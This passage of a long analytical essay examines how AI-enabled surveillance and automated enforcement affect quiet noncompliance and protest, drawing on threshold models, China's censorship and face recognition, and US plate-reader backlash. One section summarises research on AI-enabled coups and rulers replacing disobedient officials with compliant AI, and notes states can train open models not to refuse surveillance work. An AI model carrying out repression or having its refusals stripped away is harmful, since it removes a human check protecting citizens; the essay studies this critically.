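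They also claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true of processing power alone, but more information can change it. Suppose the state runs everyone on the list through a second check that is also 99% accurate and makes different mistakes. About 100 innocent people remain, along with nearly all of the ten threats, and the 20 officers can finish in three days. A third such check would leave about one innocent person.

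The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that the two checks make different mistakes. A nurse who works nights, uses a foreign messaging app to call her sister and often turns her phone off might look suspicious to any program that analyses her phone records. If half of the original false alarms come from oddities that fool both checks, about 5,050 innocent people stay on the list instead of 100. Running a second program on the same data is therefore of limited use, but a different kind of data, such as the content of her messages, would help a lot. The 99% figure is also generous, because dissidents change their behaviour to avoid notice and no government has shown that it can predict dissent with anything close to that accuracy.

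False alarms restrain only a government that cares about them, and the authorities in Xinjiang evidently did not. A government also loses little from its mistakes if it merely adds 10,000 people to a watch list. Governments that fear the anger of the wrongly accused have a reason to hold back, which protects a dissident's innocent neighbours and sometimes the dissident.

Mass rule-breakers don't get this protection. If 30% of the million people break a rule, the same system correctly flags 297,000 of them and wrongly flags 7,000 others, so only about one flagged person in 43 is innocent. If 1% break the rule, the system flags 9,900 guilty people and 9,900 innocent ones. Above that level, most flags are correct, and violators have to rely on being too many to punish.

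Quiet noncompliance is therefore most exposed when it is neither rare nor widespread. Suppose 300 people break the rule in the population of 10,000, where the authority can impose 500 sanctions. The system flags 297 of them and 97 innocent people, and the authority can sanction all 394. The violators are too common to be hidden by false alarms, but far fewer than the 2,500 needed to overwhelm enforcement. Evasion that starts small and grows has to pass through this range.

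### Language models in state monitoring

Until recently, only a person could read a message in context and judge whether the writer was joking, so the most useful kind of second check was expensive. Large language models can now attempt this judgment cheaply. Several governments and their contractors have shown interest, but outsiders mostly see plans and sales pitches, and rarely a system in use.

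Some of the clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, because people have tried to use its models for this work. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool that runs on other companies' models. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), the promotional material explained how the tool's findings could go to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would have compared transport bookings with police records to warn when people on a list travelled. Another user sought promotional material for a "probe" that could scan six social media platforms, including X, Facebook and TikTok, for political and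 religious content.

OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used either system, and it called its findings a limited snapshot. In June 2026 it reported another group of users, whose prompts resembled the language of China's public security system. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) recounts that they asked the model to design a system that would collect posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send out risk alerts. The model gave them 500 words of general advice about storing data. These users evidently still lacked such a system, or wanted a better one.

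Censorship inside China is further along. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked set of 133,000 items for training a language model to recognise sensitive posts. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of the online censorship and deletes banned material within seconds. The search company Baidu sells software that sorts posts into high-risk and ordinary queues and sends borderline cases to human reviewers, whose decisions are used to train the model further. The researchers also read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people to understand satire, coded language and posts in Uyghur or Tibetan. They expect better models to reduce that need, and it has probably fallen already, because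 language models have improved a great deal since the research was done.

Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is more hopeful in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that AI censorship has limits. He argues that the more people censor themselves or speak in code, the fewer examples of open dissent a model has to learn from. He thinks the risk of overload is greatest during unrest, when new slogans appear faster than the software can learn them and there are too few human moderators to fill the gap. He gives the example of the blank sheets of paper that Chinese protesters held up in 2022. His argument is strongest for the first hours or days of a new slogan or symbol, because once moderators have labelled a few examples, the software can deal with the rest.

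It is unclear whether cheaper detection has made control cheaper overall. Sania and colleagues describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, but Law notes that nobody knows whether AI has cut China's total spending on "stability maintenance", the official term for domestic security. One Taiwanese estimate put this spending at 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. The state may have used the money it saved on surveillance to watch more people.

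In the United States, too, government agencies increasingly use AI to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026). Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the immigration agency ICE was still looking for private contractors to run a round-the-clock monitoring programme. The plan suggests that ICE did not expect software to do all the monitoring.

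### Penalties without an official

Swamping stops working if the authority can sanction every violator, which is already nearly possible online. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts how a user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. The same thing happened when another user tried the phrase. A million people sending that joke would not have strained the system any more than one, and they could have got round it only by finding words the filter did not block.

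Companies have also automated heavier penalties. Ryan and colleagues describe moderation software from Tencent, which owns WeChat, that scores users for risk and increases the penalty for repeated or severe violations. Baidu's product works similarly. The companies impose these penalties by withholding services they control, so they don't need the user's cooperation.

Imprisoning people still takes judges, cells and guards, but AI can speed up parts of the process. In 2025, Anhui province introduced software for routine cases such as theft and dangerous driving, and it reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50–70%. If review time were the only constraint, the same prosecutors could handle 2 to 3.3 times as many cases. In the example of 10,000 people, that would raise capacity from 500 to between 1,000 and about 1,670, and the tipping point from 2,500 violators to between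 5,000 and about 8,300. Universal violation would still be stable, but much harder to reach. In practice the gain would be smaller, because courts and prisons also have limited capacity.

Two older cases from democracies better show what happens when software imposes financial penalties. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared earnings with their tax records and automatically sent demands for the difference. At its height it sent about 20,000 letters a week, whereas officials had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The scheme spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, which created false debts for people with irregular work, and it left them to prove they owed nothing. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS accused people of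 unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, often with no official involved. When the state re-examined about 22,000 of the system's decisions, it found 93% were wrong.

These error rates are far higher than the 1% in the calibration example, and neither government noticed the problem quickly. Refusals to pay were too few to stop the schemes. In Australia, a legal challenge led the government to abandon its method in 2019, and lawsuits forced changes in Michigan.

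Little comparable information exists for China. Academics who watched Shanghai prosecutors use the 206 System, a program that helps handle criminal cases, found that prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but not how accurate it was. Prosecutors who depart from the recommendation of another Shanghai system must explain why and get approval, so it is easier to agree with the software. During the pandemic, China's health codes could confine people to their homes by turning red on their phones, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that some people got no clear explanation and had no workable way to appeal.

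Appeals can overload automated enforcement because a human usually has to hear them. Suppose the authority automatically fines all 10,000 violators, but suspends each appealed fine until a tribunal has heard the case, and the tribunal can hear 500 cases per period. If everyone appeals, the bottleneck moves from the police to the tribunal, and the violators are nearly as safe as before. A government can prevent this by collecting fines before hearing appeals, charging people who lose, or letting software decide the appeals. Automated fines therefore leave the most room for mass refusal where people have a legal right to a hearing.

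Punishing many people at once can also disrupt work and services, even when the punishment is automated. If the authority blocked the travel cards of 3,000 of its 10,000 people, it would need no extra staff, but buses would run half empty, shops and hospitals would be short of workers, and employers who had broken no rule would start to complain. It could avoid much of this with a lighter penalty, such as a small deduction from each person's bank account, which would raise money and let everyone keep working.

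## Reliance on officials and contractors, and what AI can replace

A town that fines drivers automatically still needs people to write the software, repair the cameras and update the vehicle register. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a general theory on this kind of dependence. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that rulers have no power of their own and get it from soldiers, clerks, engineers and taxpayers, who can stop cooperating. For example, a dictator who orders an arrest needs people to type the warrant and drive the van.

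In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, one of Sharp's cases, mutinous troops seized Berlin and installed a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, officials at the central bank would not release money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days.

Established governments usually have time to replace people who refuse orders. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army based near Beijing, refused to lead it against the protesters in the capital. The Chinese leadership arrested him, put other officers in charge of his troops and brought in units from distant provinces. Brian Martin criticized Sharp's theory for treating obedience as an individual choice and neglecting the pay, careers and social divisions that keep people at their posts. Refusal is most likely to stop a ruler when many people refuse at once, or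 when nobody else can do their jobs.

### How officials bend rules

Most unwilling officials never refuse openly. Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare caseworkers in effect make policy, because they have more cases than they can handle and must choose which to pursue. Some people who apply the law also falsify the record. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth at least 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries who thought this excessive often valued the goods at 39 shillings.

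In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates found that most of the American public employees they studied worked hard, and that their own preferences and their colleagues' attitudes influenced them more than supervision did. If that holds elsewhere, foot-dragging should be most common where officials share the public's dislike of a rule. During Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, so many New Yorkers drank that the state repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. That left enforcement mostly to a small force of federal agents, which made drinkers even less likely to be punished.

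The earlier example of 10,000 people can show how much this matters. With 500 sanctions, the tipping point there was 2,500 violators. Now suppose that officials become less willing to punish as violation spreads, because more of the violators are their neighbours. If a tenth of the population breaks the rule, 90% of officials are willing to enforce it, and if half does, only half are. With V violators, the number of sanctions is

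$$500\left(1-\frac{V}{10{,}000}\right)$$

With 2,000 violators, officials impose 400 sanctions and the risk of being sanctioned is exactly 20%, so the tipping point drops from 2,500 to 2,000. Officials' reluctance also makes hiring more of them less effective. An authority able to impose 3,000 sanctions could restore compliance from any starting point if its staff were always willing. With reluctant officials, it can do so only while fewer than 6,000 people are breaking the rule. If everybody is breaking it, extra officials drawn from the same population will not punish anyone, however many are hired.

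Officials sometimes strictly enforce unpopular rules, though. Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li found in *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (1999) that local officials enforced unpopular policies that their superiors could measure, such as birth limits, and neglected popular ones that were harder to measure. A ruler who can measure results and tie promotions to them can therefore overcome a good deal of officials' sympathy for the public, but this also gives officials a reason to falsify the figures.

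### Officials and their surveillance systems

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect Chinese officials to tamper with security data to suit their superiors. If Beijing demands stability, local authorities may suppress alerts or report fewer incidents, and if it demands vigilance, they may exaggerate the threat to look diligent. Companies that sell surveillance software also overstate its reliability. These distortions are plausible, but Anastasopoulos and Lian do not measure how often they happen.

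*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone and colleagues, compared air pollution figures in Chinese cities just before and after monitoring became automatic. Reported concentrations of coarse particles jumped by 35% and stayed higher. Local officials had evidently been understating pollution, and automation stopped much of that, but not all. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the air intakes of automatic monitors, and a court later jailed them.

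Officials can probably hide security alerts more easily than pollution. An official can close an alert about a person as a false alarm, and Beijing has no second instrument to check that decision.

Some officials have resisted more directly. In 2019 the New York Times published leaked documents about Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county in Xinjiang. He built two large detention camps and filled them, then quietly released more than 7,000 inmates, partly because he feared that mass detention would anger residents and hurt the local economy. The party removed and prosecuted him. It also watched its other officials more closely, and in 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into party members in Xinjiang over their conduct in what it called the fight against separatism.

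Police and judges in democracies often override software for reasons other than sympathy for the people affected. Researchers from the University of Essex observed six trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019, and assessed 42 of the system's matches. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom they lost in the crowd. The system had misidentified 14 of the 22 people they stopped. Officers ignored matches because they doubted the software, so the trials do not show whether they would have ignored accurate matches to avoid enforcing a rule they disliked. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits within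 a few years.

Human reviewers can also be a very weak check. Sania and colleagues cite reports about Lavender, a system with an error rate of about 10% that recommends targets to the Israeli military in Gaza. To meet performance standards, analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each recommendation and checked only that the target was male. The Israeli military maintains that analysts verify every target against international law and its own directives.

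### American number-plate readers

Since 2025, American local governments have ended many contracts for AI-enabled surveillance, most of them with Flock Safety. ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026) reported that volunteers had mapped more than 135,000 license plate readers, about four-fifths of them Flock's.

Cancellations accelerated in 2026. EFF, a digital rights group, counted at least 23 jurisdictions that ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programmes in 2025. Politico counted more than 50 cities and counties that cancelled or switched off plate readers between January and early August 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, reported figures from the nonprofit Secure Justice showing that another 90 or more ended Flock contracts in August alone. The longest list, by the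 Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, has 284 cancellations, including one dated October 2026, and leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. But Sania and colleagues put the number of cities with Flock cameras at over 6,000, so even the longest list covers fewer than one in twenty.

Officials at several levels made these decisions. The council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 in August to stop using the readers after weeks of public comment (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). Texas's governor barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and Florida's transport department banned all plate readers from state highways. Several Florida sheriffs then gave up all their Flock cameras. The Los Angeles police declined to renew their Flock contract in a dispute over who owned the data. An audit had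 just found that the police had investigated 161 car owners in two months whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. The police were still negotiating with the company in September.

Alleged misuse by police did much to discredit Flock's cameras. Authorities alleged that one officer in Kentucky had used them to track his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times, and Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees over alleged abuse. In November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to end its contract. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract, turn off ALPR cameras* (2026) reports that several members had changed their minds around the time it emerged that an officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence. A surveillance system that relies on thousands of police officers gives some of them the chance to abuse it, and voters then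 hear about the abuse.

This is the clearest recent example of a population getting officials to withdraw a surveillance programme, but quiet noncompliance had little to do with it. Residents packed meetings and marched, and campaigners mapped the cameras. People in at least 36 states vandalised them, but that is sabotage rather than quiet noncompliance. Reports of the council votes do not mention drivers hiding their plates. The protesters could also vote out their councils, which Uyghurs in Xinjiang cannot do.

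Relying on a contractor meant that councils could cancel the contract, but it also reduced their control. NPR (2026) reported that many city officials learned only afterwards that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched their data. Flock maintains that only its customers decide who can see their data. The police oversight board in Berkeley, California (Berkeley PAB, 2026) cites a case from Eugene, Oregon, where Flock reactivated a camera that the police had ordered it to shut down, and the police found out from a resident.

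Flock is laying off 28% of its staff, possibly more than 350 people, after cuts in October (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). Contracts lost in the backlash are probably part of the reason. But Flock's competitors see an opportunity (Diaz, 2026, *Flock Safety alternatives*), and a city that switches to one of them keeps the surveillance.

### The argument that AI removes the check

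Many researchers expect AI to free rulers from their dependence on officials. Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that security forces may overthrow a government, or stand aside while others do, if it antagonises them too much or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Automating the security forces weakens that restraint on the government. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a dictator who suppresses uprisings with a totally loyal police force and army of drones and robots. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI that replaces those people could let a small group seize power without them.

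Applied to the enforcement of unpopular rules, the argument runs:

1. A ruler needs many people to enforce an unpopular rule.
2. AI can do so much of their work that the ruler needs far fewer of them.
3. AI systems carry out orders that some people would refuse.
4. AI makes it easier to catch the remaining staff if they drag their feet.
5. Officials' unwillingness therefore no longer limits the ruler.

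Controlling a population has historically required many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full-time and had well over 150,000 informers, in a country of about 16 million.

AI has already reduced the number of people a state needs for much of this work. By late 2026, software agents could complete tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a state can automate much of the reading, matching and report-writing that Stasi office staff once did. But people still make arrests, carry out evictions, repair cameras and type in many of the records, and humanoid robots are still in trials.

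However, a ruler can escape foot-dragging without replacing everyone. Suppose a city needs 3,000 people to enforce a hated rule, with 2,400 at desks and 600 on patrol or repairing equipment. Only 1,000 residents support the rule enough to enforce it willingly, so the other 2,000 posts go to people who need the wage and do as little as they can. If software takes over 90% of the desk work but none of the patrols or repairs, the city needs only 840 people and can fill every post with a supporter. In practice, some supporters would lack the skills to maintain a database or repair a camera, so the city would still depend on a few unwilling specialists.

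Officials may hesitate to report neighbours or friends, but an AI model has no social ties to the people it flags. Some commercial models refuse to help with surveillance, and OpenAI has closed accounts that tried to use its models for it. But a state can run a freely available model on its own computers and train it not to refuse. Staff at technology companies can also object, though governments can often hire other companies. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, which continued the programme with other companies.

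Rulers also have their own reasons to keep people who might disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for people to disobey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false, and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The risk of such false warnings gives generals a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a government loses far less when an automated system fines the wrong driver.

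Software can also help a ruler supervise the staff who remain, for example by flagging an officer who dismisses unusually many alerts. Reported pollution rose after Chinese cities automated their monitors, which suggests that such checks can work. But they only work if someone in charge wants to know what they show. Flock's system logged searches, yet an officer allegedly looked up one woman thousands of times. Sania and colleagues note that the company could not detect abuse by its users.

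Even if AI can do the work of many officials and police, the ruler ends up dependent on different people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes how AI raises a state's capacity while making its leader dependent on the agents and providers who run it. In the worst case, officials keep signing orders while the digital infrastructure determines which policies are possible. A ruler might swap 100,000 police officers for a few hundred engineers and a chip supplier, and those engineers would be much harder to replace than Xu Qinxian was.

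People who quietly break rules still lose influence when a ruler replaces local police with engineers. A village policeman who sees half the village ignoring a rule drinks with some of the offenders and has to go on living there, so their noncompliance puts pressure on him every day. That pressure barely reaches an engineer in a distant data centre, who sees only a number. The ruler can therefore still depend on other people without depending on anyone the public can influence.

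### What the control loop still needs

Data collection still needs the consent of the people who control the sites and networks. Florida's transport department could remove every plate reader from the state's highways with one order. But governments can bypass some of these people. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes India's Central Monitoring System, which lets the government tap communications without going through the phone companies. Nobody at a phone company then has the chance to question a request or even know about it.

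At the identification step, a registrar who copies addresses carelessly or never follows up on a missing form can do as much damage as a driver who lies. Barez and colleagues argue that even a partial loss of accuracy can make repression harder. They are discussing tools that citizens could use, such as software that disguises faces, but sloppy record-keeping by officials would have a similar effect.

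Judging people's behaviour needs the least cooperation, since a human review can be as cursory as the 20-second checks in Gaza.

Physical sanctions still need willing staff, because somebody has to go to the address and face the neighbours. Rulers can avoid much of this reliance on staff by replacing physical penalties with digital ones, but they still need staff to punish people who have no bank account, licence or phone to block, and to deal with crowds who refuse to leave a street.

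AI has helped rulers least with the last step, adjusting the rules. Software can summarise a month's alerts from every county in seconds, but if a county official has closed real alerts as false alarms, his county will look calm in the summary.

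## How hidden noncompliance turns into open protest, or fails to

Hidden noncompliance may make a county look calm to its residents as well as in its ruler's summary. A resident who keeps a false address doesn't tell strangers about it, so others with false addresses don't learn that anyone else is doing the same. This makes open protest harder to start, because most people won't take a risk in public until they have seen others do so.

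### Participation thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group he would have to see join before he did. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for him. The drawbacks shrink as the riot grows, because a larger crowd overwhelms the police and makes arrest less likely. The same definition applies to striking, refusing to pay a fine and any other yes-or-no choice.

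Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins him, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first man still breaks his window, but nobody joins him. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and solid citizens watching a troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

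The jump also occurs when thresholds follow a bell curve. If the average threshold is 25, about six people riot when the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds vary) is 12.2, and nearly everybody does when it is 12.3.

If people see only half of all acts, the person in the original crowd who needs to see one rioter will join only when two people are rioting. Only one is, so the chain stops after the first person, although nobody has become less willing to join. If each act instead has an even chance of being seen, the chain can get further, but only while every act so far has been visible. The chance of it reaching ten people is 1 in 512.

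Concealment limits participation less when many people are willing to go first. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people will take part even if nobody else does, and that the other 80 have thresholds from 1 to 80. If everyone can see every act, all 100 take part. If half of the acts are visible, participation stops at 40, and if a tenth are visible, it stops at 22. The concealment that keeps quiet noncompliance safe therefore also keeps it from encouraging others. Drivers who muddy their plates escape the fine because nobody can tell whether the mud is deliberate, so their neighbours don't learn that the trick is common.

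The trade-off is milder when neighbours can see more than the state can. Vietnamese villagers knew which families were skimping on work in the collective's fields, while an inspector could see only that the fields had weeds. AI-enabled control tends to reverse this advantage. A camera can record an offence that no neighbour saw, and the state can read a message that its software deletes before the writer's friends see it. People can still act visibly without revealing who they are, by wearing a mask in a crowd or writing on a wall at night, but face recognition threatens this option more than any other.

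Real people also follow their thresholds less exactly than the people in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020) simulates people who occasionally join before their threshold is met, or fail to join after it is. With an average error rate of about 3%, a single gap in the thresholds rarely stopped the chain, and groups without anyone willing to go first sometimes started anyway. Both effects were stronger in larger groups, so one missing person is unlikely to determine whether protest spreads through a whole country. Concealment is harder to overcome, because an impulsive act that nobody sees doesn't encourage anyone.

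Some people are also less likely to protest when they expect a big crowd. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* tested this on German activists by changing the turnout they expected. According to the University of Cologne, left-wing activists were 5.8% more likely to take part when they expected a high turnout, while right-wing activists were 6.1% more likely to take part when they expected a low one. The researchers think the left-wing activists had stronger networks and enjoyed the event more. These were lawful demonstrations where nobody needed a crowd for protection, so the result may not carry over to countries that imprison protesters.

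### Private and public preferences

While people wait for others to act, they usually behave as if they were content. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) built a theory of revolution on this behaviour. He called professing a view in public that one does not hold in private preference falsification. In his model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. Nobody expects to change who governs, so people consider only how each choice affects them personally. Supporting a side brings rewards that grow with the number of its public supporters. Professing a false view compromises a person's integrity, and the loss is greater the further the public view is from the private one.

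A simplified version shows how the two considerations interact. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and let S be the share of people she expects to support the opposition publicly. Suppose that the reward for joining a side equals that side's share of supporters, and that honesty is worth 1 minus the distance between her public and private views. Supporting the government is then worth (1 − S) + (1 − x) to her, and supporting the opposition is worth S + x. She sides with the opposition if

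$$S > 1 - x$$

A person with a private preference of 0.7 will therefore speak out once she expects more than 30% of people to do so. In a country where everyone had that preference, everyone would privately like to replace the government. But if they all expect no opposition, they all publicly support it, and none of them gains by speaking out alone. If some accident then convinces them that 31% are about to speak out, they will all speak out.

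Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, his eventual successor, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Louis XVI considered the French middle class his strongest base of support. Two days before the Tsar fell in 1917, his wife dismissed a general strike in the capital as a "hooligan movement" that would soon pass. After each revolution, people revealed grievances they had hidden, and historians used those grievances to explain why it had been inevitable.

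Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989. People there had hidden their dislike of communist governments so well that they misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising. In a poll a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

The theory explains surprise protests better than it predicts them, because private preferences are hard to measure in advance and a country may be quiet because most of its people are content. Rulers also struggle to tell what people privately think. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that when people feign loyalty because they think the state sees everything, compliance figures can mislead the leaders who rely on them. Well-hidden evasion inflates those figures further.

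A state that reads private messages might understand its people better than the Shah of Iran did, because people complain to friends about things they would never say in public. It could even learn how widespread discontent is before citizens do, and act first. But frightened people are careful about what they type, and officials have reasons to play down bad news in their reports.

### Leipzig, 1989

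Demonstrations can correct people's mistaken beliefs about one another. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied 42 mass Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. People knew about their own bad experiences with the regime but not how many others had had them. Lohmann interpreted the protests as an informational cascade, in which turnout gradually revealed how bad the regime was. In her theory, onlookers learn little from people who would protest under any government, and more when moderates join in or the crowd is larger than they expected. A movement can even collapse after a huge demonstration if people expected a larger one.

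In Granovetter's model, rioters join because a larger crowd makes them safer, whereas demonstrators in Lohmann's model also learn from the crowd's size. Cameras that identify everybody in a square make a crowd less safe, but they do not stop people learning from its size. To do that, a state has to suppress news of the crowd.

East Germans had good reason to fear protesting. A revolt in June 1953 drew 500,000 people, the government suppressed it violently, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years (Lohmann, 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). St Nicholas Church in Leipzig had held Monday peace prayers from the early 1980s, and few people usually came. About 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* From 25 September people marched on thirteen Mondays in a row, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000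 on 6 November. The Berlin Wall opened three days later.

The turning point was 9 October, when the security forces let a very large crowd march without attacking it. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, a study of Leipzig by Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, no group had organised the gathering. The usual figure for the crowd is 70,000, but *LEGIDA gezählt* (Pravemann and Poppe, 2015) calls this an arbitrary estimate and cites Opp's calculation of 124,500 to 166,000. Onlookers responded to what they believed about the crowd, so even a theory based on turnout depends on rumours and guesses.

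Quiet noncompliance helped prepare the way for the East German protests of autumn 1989. After Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. They made no demands and followed no leaders, but West German television, which most East Germans could receive, showed them arriving. Unlike tax evasion or careless work, their departure gave people at home a rough idea of how many others were dissatisfied.

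Lohmann also showed how much depends on people's expectations. In a simple example from her 1997 essay, ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three of them revolt. Each gains 1 if the revolt succeeds, and pays a private cost between 0 and 1 for taking part. There are three outcomes in which nobody would do better by changing only her own behaviour. In the first, nobody revolts. In the second, each person has a 3.6% chance of joining, and the revolt has less than a 0.5% chance of success. In the third, each has a 28% chance of joining, and the revolt has about a 57% chance of success. The people and their costs are the same in all three, and only their expectations of one another differ.

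Opp disputed this approach, arguing that people had joined because they overestimated their own influence. Surveys of Leipzig residents in 1990 seemed to support him. Lohmann objected that people who have just won a revolution are likely to remember having mattered, and that her model produces protest without assuming that people overestimate their influence. Opp replied that surveys reveal far more about protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions does. Lohmann's objection to the surveys is strong, but her ten-person example does not show why hundreds of thousands would turn out, a limitation she acknowledges in such models generally.

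### Face recognition and unrest in China

The best measurement of how AI affects open protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They collected records of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They also went through 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 that police and other public security bodies had signed with face recognition companies.

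When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had more unrest than usual in one quarter, its police bought more face recognition in the next. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying face recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

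If places with more unrest buy more face recognition, a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of unrest, which makes it hard to tell whether it works. Beraja and colleagues therefore needed something that affects unrest but isn't affected by police purchases, and they chose the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can keep people at home, while a drought or flood can anger them.

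The researchers combined 18 weather measures with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, and used an algorithm to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Weather alone predicted little. They then tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in prefectures whose police had already acquired more facial recognition technology.

Weather that favors protest raised unrest less where there was more face recognition. With an average stock of face recognition, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation larger, the increase was 0.69, or about a quarter less. A larger combined stock of face recognition and cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half, but cameras alone made no difference. Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and state banks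 had no clear effect either, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run cities.

The fall of a quarter is in the effect of weather on unrest, not in total unrest. In average weather, a larger stock of face recognition made almost no difference to unrest, and prefectures that had built up both face recognition and cameras had more of it, probably because troubled places buy more of both. The estimate is also somewhat uncertain, since it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the paper's four versions. Beraja and colleagues write that they "cannot directly estimate" the effect of purchases on later unrest, and they do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

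Even if the estimate is right, it provides very little evidence about quiet noncompliance. The data cover protests, demands and threats that reached the news, and only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. Someone who used a false address or stopped carrying a phone does not appear in the data. Unrest may have fallen because people gave up their grievances, became frightened, or switched to evasion that police could not see. The result fits the idea that face recognition raises participation thresholds by making it more dangerous to go first, but does not test it directly.

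The study also concerns local unrest, where weather kept some people at home while others went out. It left open whether the technology can contain discontent that breaks out across a country at once. *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) reported that the researchers were turning to Chinese exports of surveillance technology. By then, China's largest wave of protest in decades had already taken place in cities full of cameras.

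### Health codes and the spread of discontent

China's health code was close to a complete control loop. From early 2020, phone apps combined test results, travel records and contacts with infected people into a green, yellow or red code. People scanned it to enter shops, stations and offices. People with a red code had to stay home. Local governments changed the rules as outbreaks came and went.

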